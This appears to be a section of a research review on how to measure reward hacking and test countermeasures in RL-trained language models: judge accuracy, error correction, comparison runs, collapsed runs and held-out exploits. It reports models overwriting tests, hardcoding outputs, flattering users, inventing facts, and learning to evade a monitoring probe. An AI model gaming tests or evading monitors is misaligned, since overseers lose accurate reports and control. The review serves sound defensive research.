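A language-model judge reads the rollout and decides whether it is a hack. It needs no special environment and can flag exploits that nobody anticipated, but its accuracy depends heavily on the task. On the contest problems in ImpossibleBench, judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating. On its SWE-bench tasks, where a solution spans several files, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

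A judge's accuracy depends just as much on what it can read. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 3,632 hacks of command-line tasks and set a judge's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest rollouts. The judge caught 82% of the hacks when it read the full record, including the model's reasoning, but only 44% when it read just the actions and their results. A judge tested on rollouts with reasoning can therefore catch far fewer hacks by a model that writes none.

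The false-positive rate is harder to measure because doing so requires rollouts known to be honest. Zhong and colleagues ran their judges on solutions to the unaltered benchmarks, read some of the flagged ones, and found that most were real cheating. The share of all the solutions that the judges flagged is therefore only an upper limit on the false-positive rate.

Model judges need to be checked against human labels even when they agree with each other, because they can make the same mistake. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as judges, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. On a set of 25 deliberately difficult cases, each judge matched the human label in only 19. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of these cases, and their shared verdict matched the human label in 18. Because the cases were chosen to be difficult,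 they overstate the judges' error rate on ordinary runs.

Human reading usually serves as the standard for the other methods, but it is slow. At a minute each, the roughly 100,000 attempts in one of Wong and colleagues' runs would take about 1,700 hours to read. Most teams read only what another detector has flagged. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 submissions this way and assumed that nearly all the others were honest, so their finding that GPT-5 missed two of twelve hacks covers only hacks that some detector caught. Reading a random sample of unflagged rollouts helps fill this gap. If a sample of 300 contains no hacks, the share of hacks among the unflagged rollouts is probably below 1%.

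Readers can also label too much behavior as hacking, especially when the model's motive is unclear. When Gemini altered the test script, it attributed the change in its reasoning to a fault in how the script handled input and output. The edit also removed a time limit, and Gabor and colleagues labelled it a hack even though the submitted program was correct. Another reader could reasonably disagree. If two readers label the same sample without knowing which condition it came from, their rate of disagreement will show how often the rule allows more than one label.

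### What to divide by

The hack rate excludes rollouts where no hack was possible, because including them would dilute it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model produces 1,000 rollouts, 200 of them in hackable environments, and hacks in 80. The rate is 40% among rollouts where a hack was possible and 8% among all rollouts. If the developer then repairs half of the hackable environments and the model behaves as before in the rest, the number of hacks falls to 40. The overall rate halves to 4%, but the rate among rollouts where a hack was possible stays at 40%.

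Hack rates also depend on the type of task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. One possible reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though METR notes that harder tasks or different supporting software could also explain the gap. The combined rate would be about 3.6% with nine HCAST runs for every RE-Bench run, and about 15% with equal numbers of each. The two conditions in a comparison therefore need the same mix of tasks, and rates by task type are more informative than one total.

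Dividing only by submissions that pass the visible tests can also distort the hack rate. In *EvilGenie*, 4.2% of Claude's submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, which is 8.7% of the submissions that passed the visible tests. A countermeasure that made the model worse at honest programming would raise the second figure even if the model hacked just as often, because fewer submissions would pass the visible tests.

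A hack rate also depends on the unit being counted. In the main comparison on Hack-Verifiable TextArena, each model played three games in a row with its memory intact, and the series counted as a hack if any game contained one. If a model hacked each game independently with 10% probability, 27% of series would contain a hack (1 − 0.9³). Real hacks cluster because a model that has found a flaw tends to reuse it, so converting one rate into the other requires the data for each game. Sampling settings also affect the rate. One of Khalifa and colleagues' models hacked in 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose its most likely next word and in 85.0% when it sampled at random. Because of such differences, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, avoids comparing numbers across papers whose procedures measured different quantities.

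### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Even with the right denominator, the share of rollouts that a judge flags isn't the share that are hacks. Let h be the true hack rate, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of hacks it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of honest rollouts it flags). The flagged rate combines the two:

flagged rate = s × h + f × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives

h = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

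Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with s and f estimated from human-labelled examples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula assumes s is larger than f, because otherwise the judge does no better than guessing.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and a countermeasure reduces flagged rollouts from 10% to 6%. The true hacking rate before the countermeasure is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. Afterwards it is (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 1.2%. The flagged rate fell by 40%, but the true rate fell by 80%, because most of the remaining flags are false alarms.

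The result is very sensitive to f when hacks are rare. If the false-positive rate is 3%, the same flagged rates imply that hacking fell from 8.0% to 3.4%. If it is 6%, hacking fell to zero, and any higher value gives a negative rate. At a true rate of 5.9%, an error of one percentage point in f shifts the estimate by about 1.1 points, while the same error in s shifts it by less than 0.1. A team with a limited budget for human labels should therefore use most of it on honest rollouts. The absolute fall in the hack rate depends much less on f than the ratio of the two hack rates does. The absolute fall equals the fall in the flagged rate divided by s − f, so it is 4.7 points when f is 5% and 4.6 points when f is 3%.

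A weak judge also magnifies random error. With a sensitivity of 44% and a false-positive rate of 5%, s − f is 0.39, so a chance fluctuation in the flagged rate is more than two and a half times as large in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and describes an alternative, which takes the hack rate in a hand-labelled sample and adjusts it by a share of the difference between the judge's flag rates on the full set and on the sample.

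When a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover the true hack rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-transaction systems, explains that a flagged rate of zero can mean either that the batch had no failures or that the judge couldn't see the kind that occurred, and only human labels can show which. The study also cautions against mixing units. Its judge's sensitivity of about 20% was the share of failure patterns it recognised, but the formula needs the share of individual failures. Likewise, a team that knows only how many exploit types its judge recognises can't use that figure in the formula, because one type may account for nearly all the hacks.

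### Keeping the monitor out of the measurement

Using one calibration for two models assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on both, and a countermeasure can break this assumption. Training against a monitor favours the hacks it misses, so its sensitivity is likely to be lower on the trained model than on the rollouts used to calibrate it. Suppose it flags 50% of rollouts in untreated runs and 25% in treated ones (again invented numbers). With the calibrated sensitivity of 90% and false-positive rate of 5%, the corrected hacking rate falls from 53% to 24%. If sensitivity on the treated model has dropped to 50%, the corrected rate falls only to 44%.

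For this reason the evaluator, the detector that measures the result, must have no influence on training. In the number puzzles, Khalifa and colleagues used the exact check of the arithmetic only for measurement, not in the reward. An evaluator can also influence training indirectly. If a team tries twenty penalty settings and keeps the one with the fewest flags from its evaluator, it has selected for whatever the evaluator misses, and it needs a fresh measurement for the final result.

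Using a different judge as the evaluator isn't enough. Wong and colleagues found that four judges were about equally accurate before training but diverged during it. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy, and models trained under one of them, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% under Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1. Simulated monitors that made random errors matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, so a single accuracy figure measured before training is a poor guide to which monitor will work.

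The three judges that were not used in training also lost 30 to 34 points of accuracy. The intervals are wide, from 12 to 48 points for GLM 5.1, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed accurate. Still, the result is a reason to distrust an unchecked judge as an evaluator, even if it wasn't used in training.

An exact check avoids the problem where one exists, and the judge can then be used only as the monitor. Otherwise, people need to label random samples of rollouts from the end of training, one from the treated runs and one from the untreated runs. Each group's measured hack rate should then be corrected using the judge's error rates on that group's sample. In the invented example above, hand-labelling the treated runs would have shown that the judge's sensitivity had dropped to 50%.

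## Telling less hacking from less learning

A model learns to solve tasks and to exploit flaws through the same updates, so a countermeasure that weakens every update will reduce both kinds of learning. Researchers therefore can't tell why hacking fell from a count of hacks alone, even a perfectly accurate one. They also have to measure how well the model does the task honestly, and compare the treated model with the model before training, a model trained in an environment with the flaws patched, and an untreated run.

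### Why slower learning lowers the hack rate

Each rewarded hack makes the next one more likely, so the hack rate rises slowly at first and then very fast. As a rough illustration based on Qwen3-4B's LeetCode runs, suppose the hack rate starts at 0.09% and the odds of a hack grow by a constant 8% per step. The rate reaches 50% at about step 90 and 91% by step 120. Suppose a countermeasure then halves the speed of all learning, so that the odds grow by only 4% per step. At step 120 the rate is about 9%, and a researcher who stops there will report a tenfold reduction, even though the rate would reach 91% by step 240.

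Many countermeasures could reduce hacking by reducing learning. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes most earlier methods as limits on how far training can move the model. These methods add a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the starting model. A strong enough penalty prevents hacking by preventing any change at all, as does a very low learning rate.

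The hack rate alone may not reveal damage to performance on the intended task, as an experiment with very small models shows. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two sets of new neurons to a model, let the rollouts that a monitor flags change only one set, and delete that set after training. During training, they also regularly train the model with that set switched off. When they left out this step, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of six simple environments and below the starting model's level in one other. On their chart, however, the average hack rate without this step is the same as for the full method and the starting model.

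### The four-way comparison

Wong and colleagues judge their treated runs against three references:

| Model | Training tasks | Countermeasure | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | none | where hacking and skill started |
| Patched run | flaw removed | none | how much the model can learn when hacking earns nothing |
| Untreated run | flaw present | none | how much hacking training produces by default |
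| Treated run | flaw present | yes | the result to be judged |

The untreated run shows how much hacking there was to prevent, so comparing the treated run with it shows whether hacking fell. But the untreated run is a poor reference for skill, because learning to hack can make a model worse at solving tasks honestly. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the number puzzles of Countdown-Code, and in two of three untreated runs the model collapsed and solved far fewer puzzles than before training. A countermeasure that kept the model from changing at all would look like a large improvement over those runs.

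Comparing the treated model with the model before training shows whether it has learned anything. Qwen3-4B solves about 12% of the LeetCode test problems before training. After 400 steps with a penalty from the Qwen3 235B judge, it solved 12.7%, which Wong and colleagues describe as slightly above the starting model and far below the patched run. Most of these runs also ended in hacking, so the penalty generally failed both to prevent hacking and to preserve learning. A researcher who compared them only with the untreated run might have concluded that the penalty protected the model's skill.

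The patched run shows how much learning the countermeasure prevented. If the treated model solves 18% of problems and the starting model 12% (invented figures), the treated model still learned something, but without the patched run, the six-point gain could be nearly all the improvement the training could produce or only a third of it. The patched run also provides a realistic target for the hack rate when the model already misbehaves before training. In the medical chat environment, the best penalties and screening rules lowered the rate by 22 to 23 points from the untreated runs, to the level of the patched runs, and no countermeasure could reasonably be expected to do better.

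If P is the share of test problems solved, one number can summarise the cost:

share of learning kept = (P treated − P before) / (P patched − P before)

The ratio of the treated model's improvement to the patched model's improvement is 1 when the treated model learned as much as the patched one, 0 when it learned nothing, and negative when training made it worse. If the patched model barely improves on the starting model, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is useless.

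### Measuring the task with the flaw removed

The training reward can't serve as P, because a hack earns the maximum reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that the reward may rise while performance on the real task gets worse.

Running the real tests on answers from the hackable environment is better, but the score depends on both the model's ability and how often it hacks. Ward and colleagues tested their Countdown-trained models on a hackable version of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The models trained without a countermeasure solved 44.6% of the problems, down from 60.5% before training, and hacked in about 29% of their answers. Some of the 16-point drop may be lost skill, and some may be problems the models hacked but could have solved.

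Researchers therefore need two sets of test results, one with the flaw present to measure hacking and one with the flaw removed to measure skill. Wong and colleagues disable the loophole in the programming problems and leave the patients' suggested diagnoses out of the medical questions. Ward and colleagues give the number puzzles without the editable files, so the model has no test to tamper with. Even then, a low score can mean that the model is still trying a hack that no longer works, which is as bad for a user as a lack of skill.

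In the biography environment, the performance measure still rewards the hack, so it ranks a penalty that failed above one that worked. Performance is the sum of scores for detail, correctness and writing quality, minus a penalty for overly simple prose. Hackable training doubles the weight of detail, and the model responds by inventing facts. Its correctness score falls from 0.23 to 0.11, but its detail score rises from 0.30 to 0.96 and its total rises from 0.96 to 1.46. Wong and colleagues' best judge penalty suppressed the invention of facts and ended with a total of 1.25, while their naive judge penalty did nothing to stop it and ended with 1.34. The correctness score alone ranks the two penalties correctly, at 0.32 for the best judge and 0.09 for the naive one. The patched run scored 0.49 for correctness.

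### Two countermeasures with the same hack rate

Suppose a team tests countermeasures A and B, which both cut hacking from 80% to 5%. All the numbers here are invented.

| Model | Hack rate, flaw present | Problems solved, flaw removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 12% |
| Patched run | 0% | 24% |
| Untreated run | 80% | 8% |
| Countermeasure A | 5% | 11% |
| Countermeasure B | 5% | 21% |

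A and B are tied on hacking. A's solve rate of 11% is above the untreated run's 8% but no better than the 12% the model had before training (first row), so comparing A only with the untreated run would make it look beneficial. B's solve rate of 21% is nine points above the rate before training. The share of learning kept is (11 − 12) / (24 − 12), or −8%, for A and (21 − 12) / (24 − 12), or 75%, for B. So B removed most of the hacking and gave up a quarter of the possible improvement, while under A the model may have hacked little only because it learned little.

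That doesn't prove that A is useless. A may have stopped both hacking and progress, or it may have slowed the whole run down. Suppose the team continues A's run from 400 steps to 1,200. If the model then solves 21% of the problems and hacking stays at 5% of answers, A works but takes three times as much computing. If hacking jumps to 70% once the solve rate reaches 15%, A has only delayed it.

### Comparing at equal progress

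Two models can train for the same number of steps but learn from very different amounts of data. Screening, for example, leaves fewer rollouts to learn from at each step. *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 report by Wong, Engels and Nanda on the early version of their environment, describes a run in which the monitor ended up discarding more than half of the rollouts. By step 200, that model had learned from far fewer rollouts than an untreated model had.

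A fairer comparison matches runs by their solve rate with the flaw removed, rather than by training step. The team saves copies of each model throughout training, tests every copy on both test sets, and compares hack rates at the point where each run first reaches a given solve rate. The first time matters because an untreated model's skill can rise and then fall as hacking takes over. As an invented example, suppose the untreated run gets from 12% to 16% before hacking breaks out at step 90. A treated run that reaches 16% at step 250 with almost no hacking, and goes on to 21%, has clearly avoided the hacking that broke out in the untreated run. If it instead starts hacking at step 260, it has followed the same path more slowly.

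Papers that claim to delay reward hacking should also report the solve rate. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* restricts updates to directions taken from clean training, and claims that this "substantially delays reward hacking". The delay is valuable if the model gets much better at its task before the hacking starts, since a developer could stop training at that point. If the method delays learning by the same factor, the developer gains nothing.

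When the solve rate barely moves, the simplest check is to train for longer. Wong and colleagues did this with the easy problems, where breakout came 70 steps later on average than with the hard ones. Neither the hack rate nor the solve rate changed much between 400 and 800 steps, so the easy problems probably did more than delay the hacking. The team did not have the budget to extend the other runs, so the penalties and screening rules on the standard hard problems haven't been tested this way.

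### What detectors do to learning

*Steering RL Training* reports that runs trained with a perfect detector did better than the patched runs, although in theory they should only do as well. The researchers used the exact label for each hack as the monitor, with either a penalty or screening, and trained three seeds of each for 200 steps. Hacking stayed at about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and both groups solved more test problems than the patched runs (p < 0.01). The researchers had not expected this and offered two tentative explanations. The patched models may have been attempting something like hacking even with no flaw to exploit, such as defining their own test functions under names that nobody was looking for. Or hacking may go together with poor reasoning in general, so that discouraging it improves the model's other work.

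There are reasons to doubt both explanations, at least for the penalty. A hack earned 3.5 points and the penalty took away 3.0, leaving 0.5, the same as for a wrong answer. In the patched environment, the same answer would fail the real tests and also get 0.5. The two conditions therefore gave almost identical rewards for identical answers, so any habit that hurt the patched models should have hurt the penalised ones too. But the prompts differed, because the patched version didn't mention a test function. Chance could also explain the difference in results. The significance test averaged each problem's scores over the three seeds and then compared problems, so it takes little account of how much a new set of runs might differ.

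The claim has also become weaker over time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper by the same team, calls the best treated models "comparable" to those trained without the flaw. In the later ten-seed experiments, screening with exact labels failed to prevent hacking in four of ten runs. The labels covered only successful hacks, so correct answers that overwrote the tests still reinforced the habit of overwriting them. Wong and colleagues conclude there that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance. The safest reading is that a perfect detector can match the patched run, which is a reference point that a treated run may slightly exceed.

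Models learn less when they are trained with a less accurate detector. In the December report, the team randomly flipped some of the exact labels to imitate detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy, and the models solved fewer problems as accuracy fell. With a 70% detector, three in ten correct solutions lose 3.0 points and end up with 0.5, the same as an unpenalized wrong answer. Wrong answers are penalized just as often, so a correct solution still earns 3.0 points more on average. But training uses only 16 attempts at each problem, few of them correct, and the random penalties obscure much of that difference. The researchers suggest that the model partly attributes the penalty to features of its code that are unrelated to hacking. Across all monitored runs, the detector's accuracy during training correlated with the final solve rate at 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening.

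The judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is the clearest real case of a countermeasure that reduced both hacking and learning. It caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks but was right only about half the time overall, because it also flagged a lot of honest work. Using it as a penalty still gave some protection against hacking, but the models learned significantly less than with the probe or the exact labels. Similarly, the inoculation prompt that protected best against hacking also reduced the solve rate most. A table of hack rates alone would have ranked these treatments near the top without showing that they also reduced learning.

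### Runs that collapse

In the extreme case, the model stops doing the task. Wong and colleagues call a run degenerate when it shows no hacking but its share of correct answers has dropped below half the starting model's, or under about 6%. This happened in 12 of their 670 runs. In one set-up, 40% of runs degenerated; its penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution.

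The way the reward is calculated explains the collapse. In that set-up an answer loses 6.0 points times the probe's score, which lies between 0 and 1. An honest but wrong attempt that the probe scores at 0.5 (an invented score) earns 0.5 − 3.0 = −2.5 points. One degenerate answer, which was only a command to print "Hello, world!", got a probe score of 0.14 and earned −0.32. In a group of failed attempts, the answer that ignores the problem earns much more than the others, so the algorithm reinforces it. Other collapsed models returned the input unchanged, filled the page with blank lines or wrote gibberish. In one run, the model was penalized steadily for about 250 steps before its correct answers disappeared, and nearly all the answers that the monitor had flagged were honest.

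A run that collapses has a hack rate of zero. Suppose, with invented results, that four of ten treated runs collapse, three end in hacking, and three stay honest and improve. Someone counting only hacks would report that seven runs succeeded, when only three did. Averages can also mislead. If four runs solve nothing and six solve 20% of the problems, the mean is 12%, which looks as if the treatment had merely prevented learning. Researchers should therefore report the solve rate of every run. Reporting how many runs collapsed is not enough, because a model whose solve rate drops from 12% to 8% would not count as collapsed.

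Control runs can also collapse. Two of the twelve cases came from runs that gave partial credit for each passed test instead of all-or-nothing scoring. In both, the model's answers grew longer until all of them hit the length limit. One of these runs was in the patched environment. A team whose only patched run failed this way would conclude that there was little to learn, and would then judge almost any countermeasure harmless.

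### When no patched run is available

In real training, developers usually can't produce a patched run because they don't know all the flaws in their environments. If they could remove them all, they would train on the fixed environments. For an experiment, a team can start with tasks whose scoring it trusts and add a flaw, so that the original tasks serve as the patched environment. The LeetCode environment and most of the others in this literature work this way, but they don't show how much a countermeasure reduces learning in a large training run with many unknown flaws.

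Part of the comparison is possible even in that case. The model before training is always available, and measuring skill requires sound test tasks, not a sound training environment. People can check a few hundred test tasks by hand far more easily than many thousands of training tasks. By comparing the model's scores on checked tasks before and after training, a team can at least tell whether the treated model improved, though not how much more it might have learned.

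The team could create the missing reference by training a model only on tasks that the team has verified. Ward and colleagues suggest that easier tasks may be simple enough to confirm as free of hacks. They propose using such tasks to keep their method from damaging the model, but the same tasks could supply a reference run. Such a run may understate how much the model could learn. In one of their controls, a model trained only on LeetCode problems it couldn't hack learned no hacking but improved only slightly at the number puzzles. Compared with so weak a reference, a countermeasure that substantially reduced learning would appear to reduce it only a little.

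Exact labels can also substitute for a patched environment. When Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded attempts at command-line tasks, they included a model trained on the same records after removing every hack that a judge model had identified. This shows roughly what a model could learn from honest data alone, but the result depends on the quality of the labels and comes from one run per method and 99 test tasks. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is a penalty based on exact labels, which gives nearly the same rewards as a patched environment. Screening with the same labels works less well as a substitute, as the four failed runs out of ten showed. A team without an automatic check could pay people to label the rollouts of a short run and use that run as its reference.

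The measured effect on learning depends on how many of the training tasks are hackable. Ward and colleagues repeated their number-puzzle experiment with a flaw in only half of the prompts and told the model in the others that only its arithmetic counted. Every method, including no countermeasure at all, then ended with roughly the same solve rate on clean puzzles, because the model could keep learning from the prompts without the flaw even while it hacked the others. An experiment in which every task is hackable may therefore exaggerate both how much hacking harms a model's skill and how much preventing it helps, compared with a training run in which most tasks are sound.

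## Testing on exploits the countermeasure has not seen

A countermeasure can preserve a model's skill and stop it from hacking its training tasks, yet teach it only to avoid one exploit. Suppose a developer subtracts reward whenever Qwen3-4B redefines run_tests(). The model might learn not to tamper with scoring at all, or it might learn only to avoid that function name and tamper with another part of the test software when it can. Either way, its hack rate on new problems with the same flaw would be close to zero.

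Developers repair the flaws they know about, so they need a countermeasure to protect them against the flaws they have missed. Only a test with a flaw the countermeasure has not seen measures that protection. Models do switch exploits. When Lyu, Zhao and Qin blocked one worthless answer, exploitation soon resumed with another.

A held-out exploit is an exploit type that researchers use only for testing, not for training or for designing the countermeasure. Keeping it out of the design is difficult. Wong and colleagues used a judge as a monitor, and its prompt never mentioned the test-overwriting loophole. But they set its threshold for flagging a rollout on examples from the same coding environment, because they found it hard to calibrate the judge any other way. Choosing between penalties by their held-out hack rates also uses the held-out exploits in the design, so a team that does this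 needs another set for the final test.

### Degrees of separation

A test can differ from training in several ways, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to pass.

| Test | What changes | What a low hack rate would support |
|---|---|---|
| New problems, same flaw | the tasks | the model has not just memorised its training problems |
| New exploit types | the flaw | the model avoids more than the trick it lost reward for |
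| New kinds of environment | the files, tools and scorer | the effect survives a change of setting |
| New domains | the subject and the nature of the hack | the effect reaches, say, flattery as well as test tampering |
| Training-time instructions removed | the wording around the task | the effect does not depend on a prompt |

The prompt change can be combined with any of the others, and it comes last because a model can pass every other test and still fail this one.

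Repeats of the runs used to build a detector do not belong in the table, since nothing has changed. Wong and colleagues built a probe from three untreated runs and used it as a penalty. The penalty kept hacking low both in repeats of those runs and in runs with new seeds, but only the models with new seeds learned to evade the probe by shifting their activations. The seed mainly set the order of the training problems, so even that small change made the detector look worse. The results on new seeds are the relevant ones, because nobody can rerun a large training run just to build a detector for it.

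The usual minimum is to evaluate the model on new problems with the same flaw, and most of the hack rates reported so far come from such evaluations. They can reveal that a model has memorised particular problems, but not whether it has stopped tampering with tests or only stopped using a certain function name. Replacing the name, as Wong and colleagues do in their test set, helps a little.

### New exploit types

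EleutherAI split its 26 exploit types in half, trained models on 371 hacked solutions from one half, and tested them on the other. The results depended on the model family and the prompt. When asked to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both exploited about 35% of the unseen flaws. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited less than 5%.

The prompted rate roughly measures a model's ability to hack, and the unprompted rate its tendency to hack. The unprompted rate was roughly 70% of the prompted rate for GPT-OSS and less than 15% for Qwen. Training on the same hacked examples raised the prompted rate in both families, but raised the unprompted rate significantly only in GPT-OSS. A countermeasure against unprompted hacking would therefore have a lot to reduce in GPT-OSS and almost nothing to reduce in Qwen.

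The examples mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. However, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to replace the function under test with a mock, a dummy stand-in, only after training. The smallest model, Qwen 3 4B, was too weak for its results to mean much. It missed many exploit types, and it did well on the type that relied only on thin test coverage because its honest code often failed on unusual inputs. Those failures look like hacking in the results but aren't.

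In its later work on predicting hacks, EleutherAI split the exploit types into 14 for training and 10 for testing, and dropped two that produced poor problems. GPT-OSS 20B, again trained by imitation, went from exploiting the test problems in about 0.03% of attempts to about 61%. It ended up using every test type, though two never passed EleutherAI's threshold of 10%. That is wide generalisation, but EleutherAI warns that the training and test exploits were closely matched in style and format. Every problem was a programming question with a flaw and a hint sufficient to exploit it. A model could have learned to follow hints in questions of this form, which would be useless almost anywhere else. One line of the write-up also describes the model's training data as the "test split". This contradicts the rest of the account and is probably a slip, but it is worth checking against the released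 data before relying on the result.

The timing of such a test also matters. The model used no exploits on four of the more complicated test types until about the 25th training step, but by the end it used them in 44% of attempts. Someone who compared a treated and an untreated model at step 15 would have found no hacks on those types in either.

### New kinds of environment

In 2024, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* described an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four datasets that rewarded bad behaviour, such as agreeing with whatever opinion a user had stated, and tested it on four others with opportunities for more serious hacking. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers per prompt, and the researchers trained it further on the answers with the highest reward. Hacking on the test datasets rose 2.6-fold on average, but the rises ranged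 from 1 percentage point on a task about an email assistant to 19 points on one about choosing code. A countermeasure tested only on the email task would therefore have had little increase to prevent. The tasks were all multiple-choice, partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand more sophisticated ones. More recently, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B have shown a similar, uneven spread of hacking to held-out environments after reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

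*Countdown-Code* offers a test closer to current practice and includes a countermeasure. Khalifa and colleagues evaluated their models, which they had trained on number puzzles, on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and a LeetCode collection. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning on the puzzles for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On LeetCode, the rates after training were 10% to 14%.

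On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had rewritten the checking function. On HumanEval, the models instead copied expected outputs from the visible tests into their code or returned a constant that happened to fit. Khalifa and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned a disposition to exploit the score rather than a particular technique. An evaluation that looked only for rewritten checking functions would have missed these hacks.

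They then tested whether penalizing hacks during the puzzle training reduced hacking on the same new problems. An honest solution earned 1 point and a hack earned 1 − p, with p set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger penalties led to less hacking. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. This is useful evidence because the penalty covered only the puzzle hacks, but hacking also fell in a different environment with a different exploit.

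The size of the effect is easier to judge against the model before training. Let B be the held-out hack rate before training, U the rate after untreated training and T the rate after treated training. The share of the spread that the countermeasure prevented is

(U − T) / (U − B)

On HumanEval this is (38 − 15) / (38 − 3), or about two-thirds. The penalised model still hacked five times as often as the model before training.

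Two weaknesses in the measurement could affect this figure. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, labeled which solutions were hacks, and it agreed with human readers on 75% to 97% of solutions, depending on the model being judged and the problem set. The rate also covers only solutions that pass the visible tests, so it would fall if the penalty produced more honest passes without reducing the number of hacks.

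### New domains

A hack in a different domain may have little in common with the one in training. Overwriting a test and flattering a user both raise the score, but they involve different skills and leave different traces. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how far both hacking and its prevention transfer between domains.

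The method trains two systems against each other. The Hacker is a language model trained to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. Ordinary training afterwards multiplies the reward for each answer by the Auditor's estimate raised to a power, so an answer that looks exploitative gets little reward. The three domains were sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), padding answers with extra length, and gaming code tests.

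Hacking itself crossed domains. A Hacker trained only on code gaming was sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2% before training, and one trained only on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The results for the countermeasure show what happens when the Auditor comes from one domain and the training takes place in another:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
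|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

When tested on each other's domains, the sycophancy and length Auditors each achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction that the domain's own Auditor achieved. On code gaming, these two Auditors achieved only 23% and 31% of the code Auditor's reduction. A team that trained on sycophancy and held out only length would have concluded that its countermeasure generalises across domains, which is mostly wrong for code.

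The weak transfer to code may also be even weaker than it looks. Beigi and colleagues measured how well each Auditor told exploits from genuine answers using the AUC, which is the probability that a detector rates a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine answer, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Between code gaming and the other domains the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, yet code gaming fell by 10 to 13 points. Weak detection may be enough to help a little, but an Auditor that discounts nearly every answer, good or bad, may also reduce hacking by reducing learning. Beigi and colleagues measure usefulness within each domain but report only hacking for transfer, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

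Wong and colleagues tested whether lessons about designing a monitor carry over to other domains. They developed their recommendations in the coding environment, then applied them to medical chat and biography writing. In the biography environment, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points compared with untreated runs. The improved probe cut it by only 9 points, and two changes that had helped in coding, easier problems and screening, made it slightly worse. The probe had caught 68% of the hacks in its training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared once the model began to invent facts. A recommendation from one domain therefore needs to be tested again in a new one, even when the detector is rebuilt for that domain.

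### Prompts without the training-time instructions

If a countermeasure works through the prompt, its result can reverse when the prompt changes. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, tried an inoculation prompt, a note describing the loophole. The same models hacked the same kind of puzzle in nearly 100% of attempts with the note and almost never without it.

The model's hack rate depends on the prompt, so neither number is its true rate. If deployed prompts never resemble the training note, the low figure is the relevant one and the countermeasure worked. But real users write things such as "just make the tests pass", and nobody knows in advance how closely a prompt must resemble the note to bring the behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a similar problem in GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code for requests framed as educational. They appeared well behaved under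 standard questions but became misaligned when the question had a similar educational framing. GPT-4o models trained on the same data showed the effect less clearly, so the effect varies between models.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) has a good template for this test, though the paper applies it to broader misbehaviour. Each model was evaluated with no system prompt, with the training-time inoculation prompt restored, with generic system prompts, with paraphrases of the inoculation prompt, and with indirect wording that invoked a persona instead of an instruction. A test of reward hacking can use the same set of prompts on every held-out exploit.

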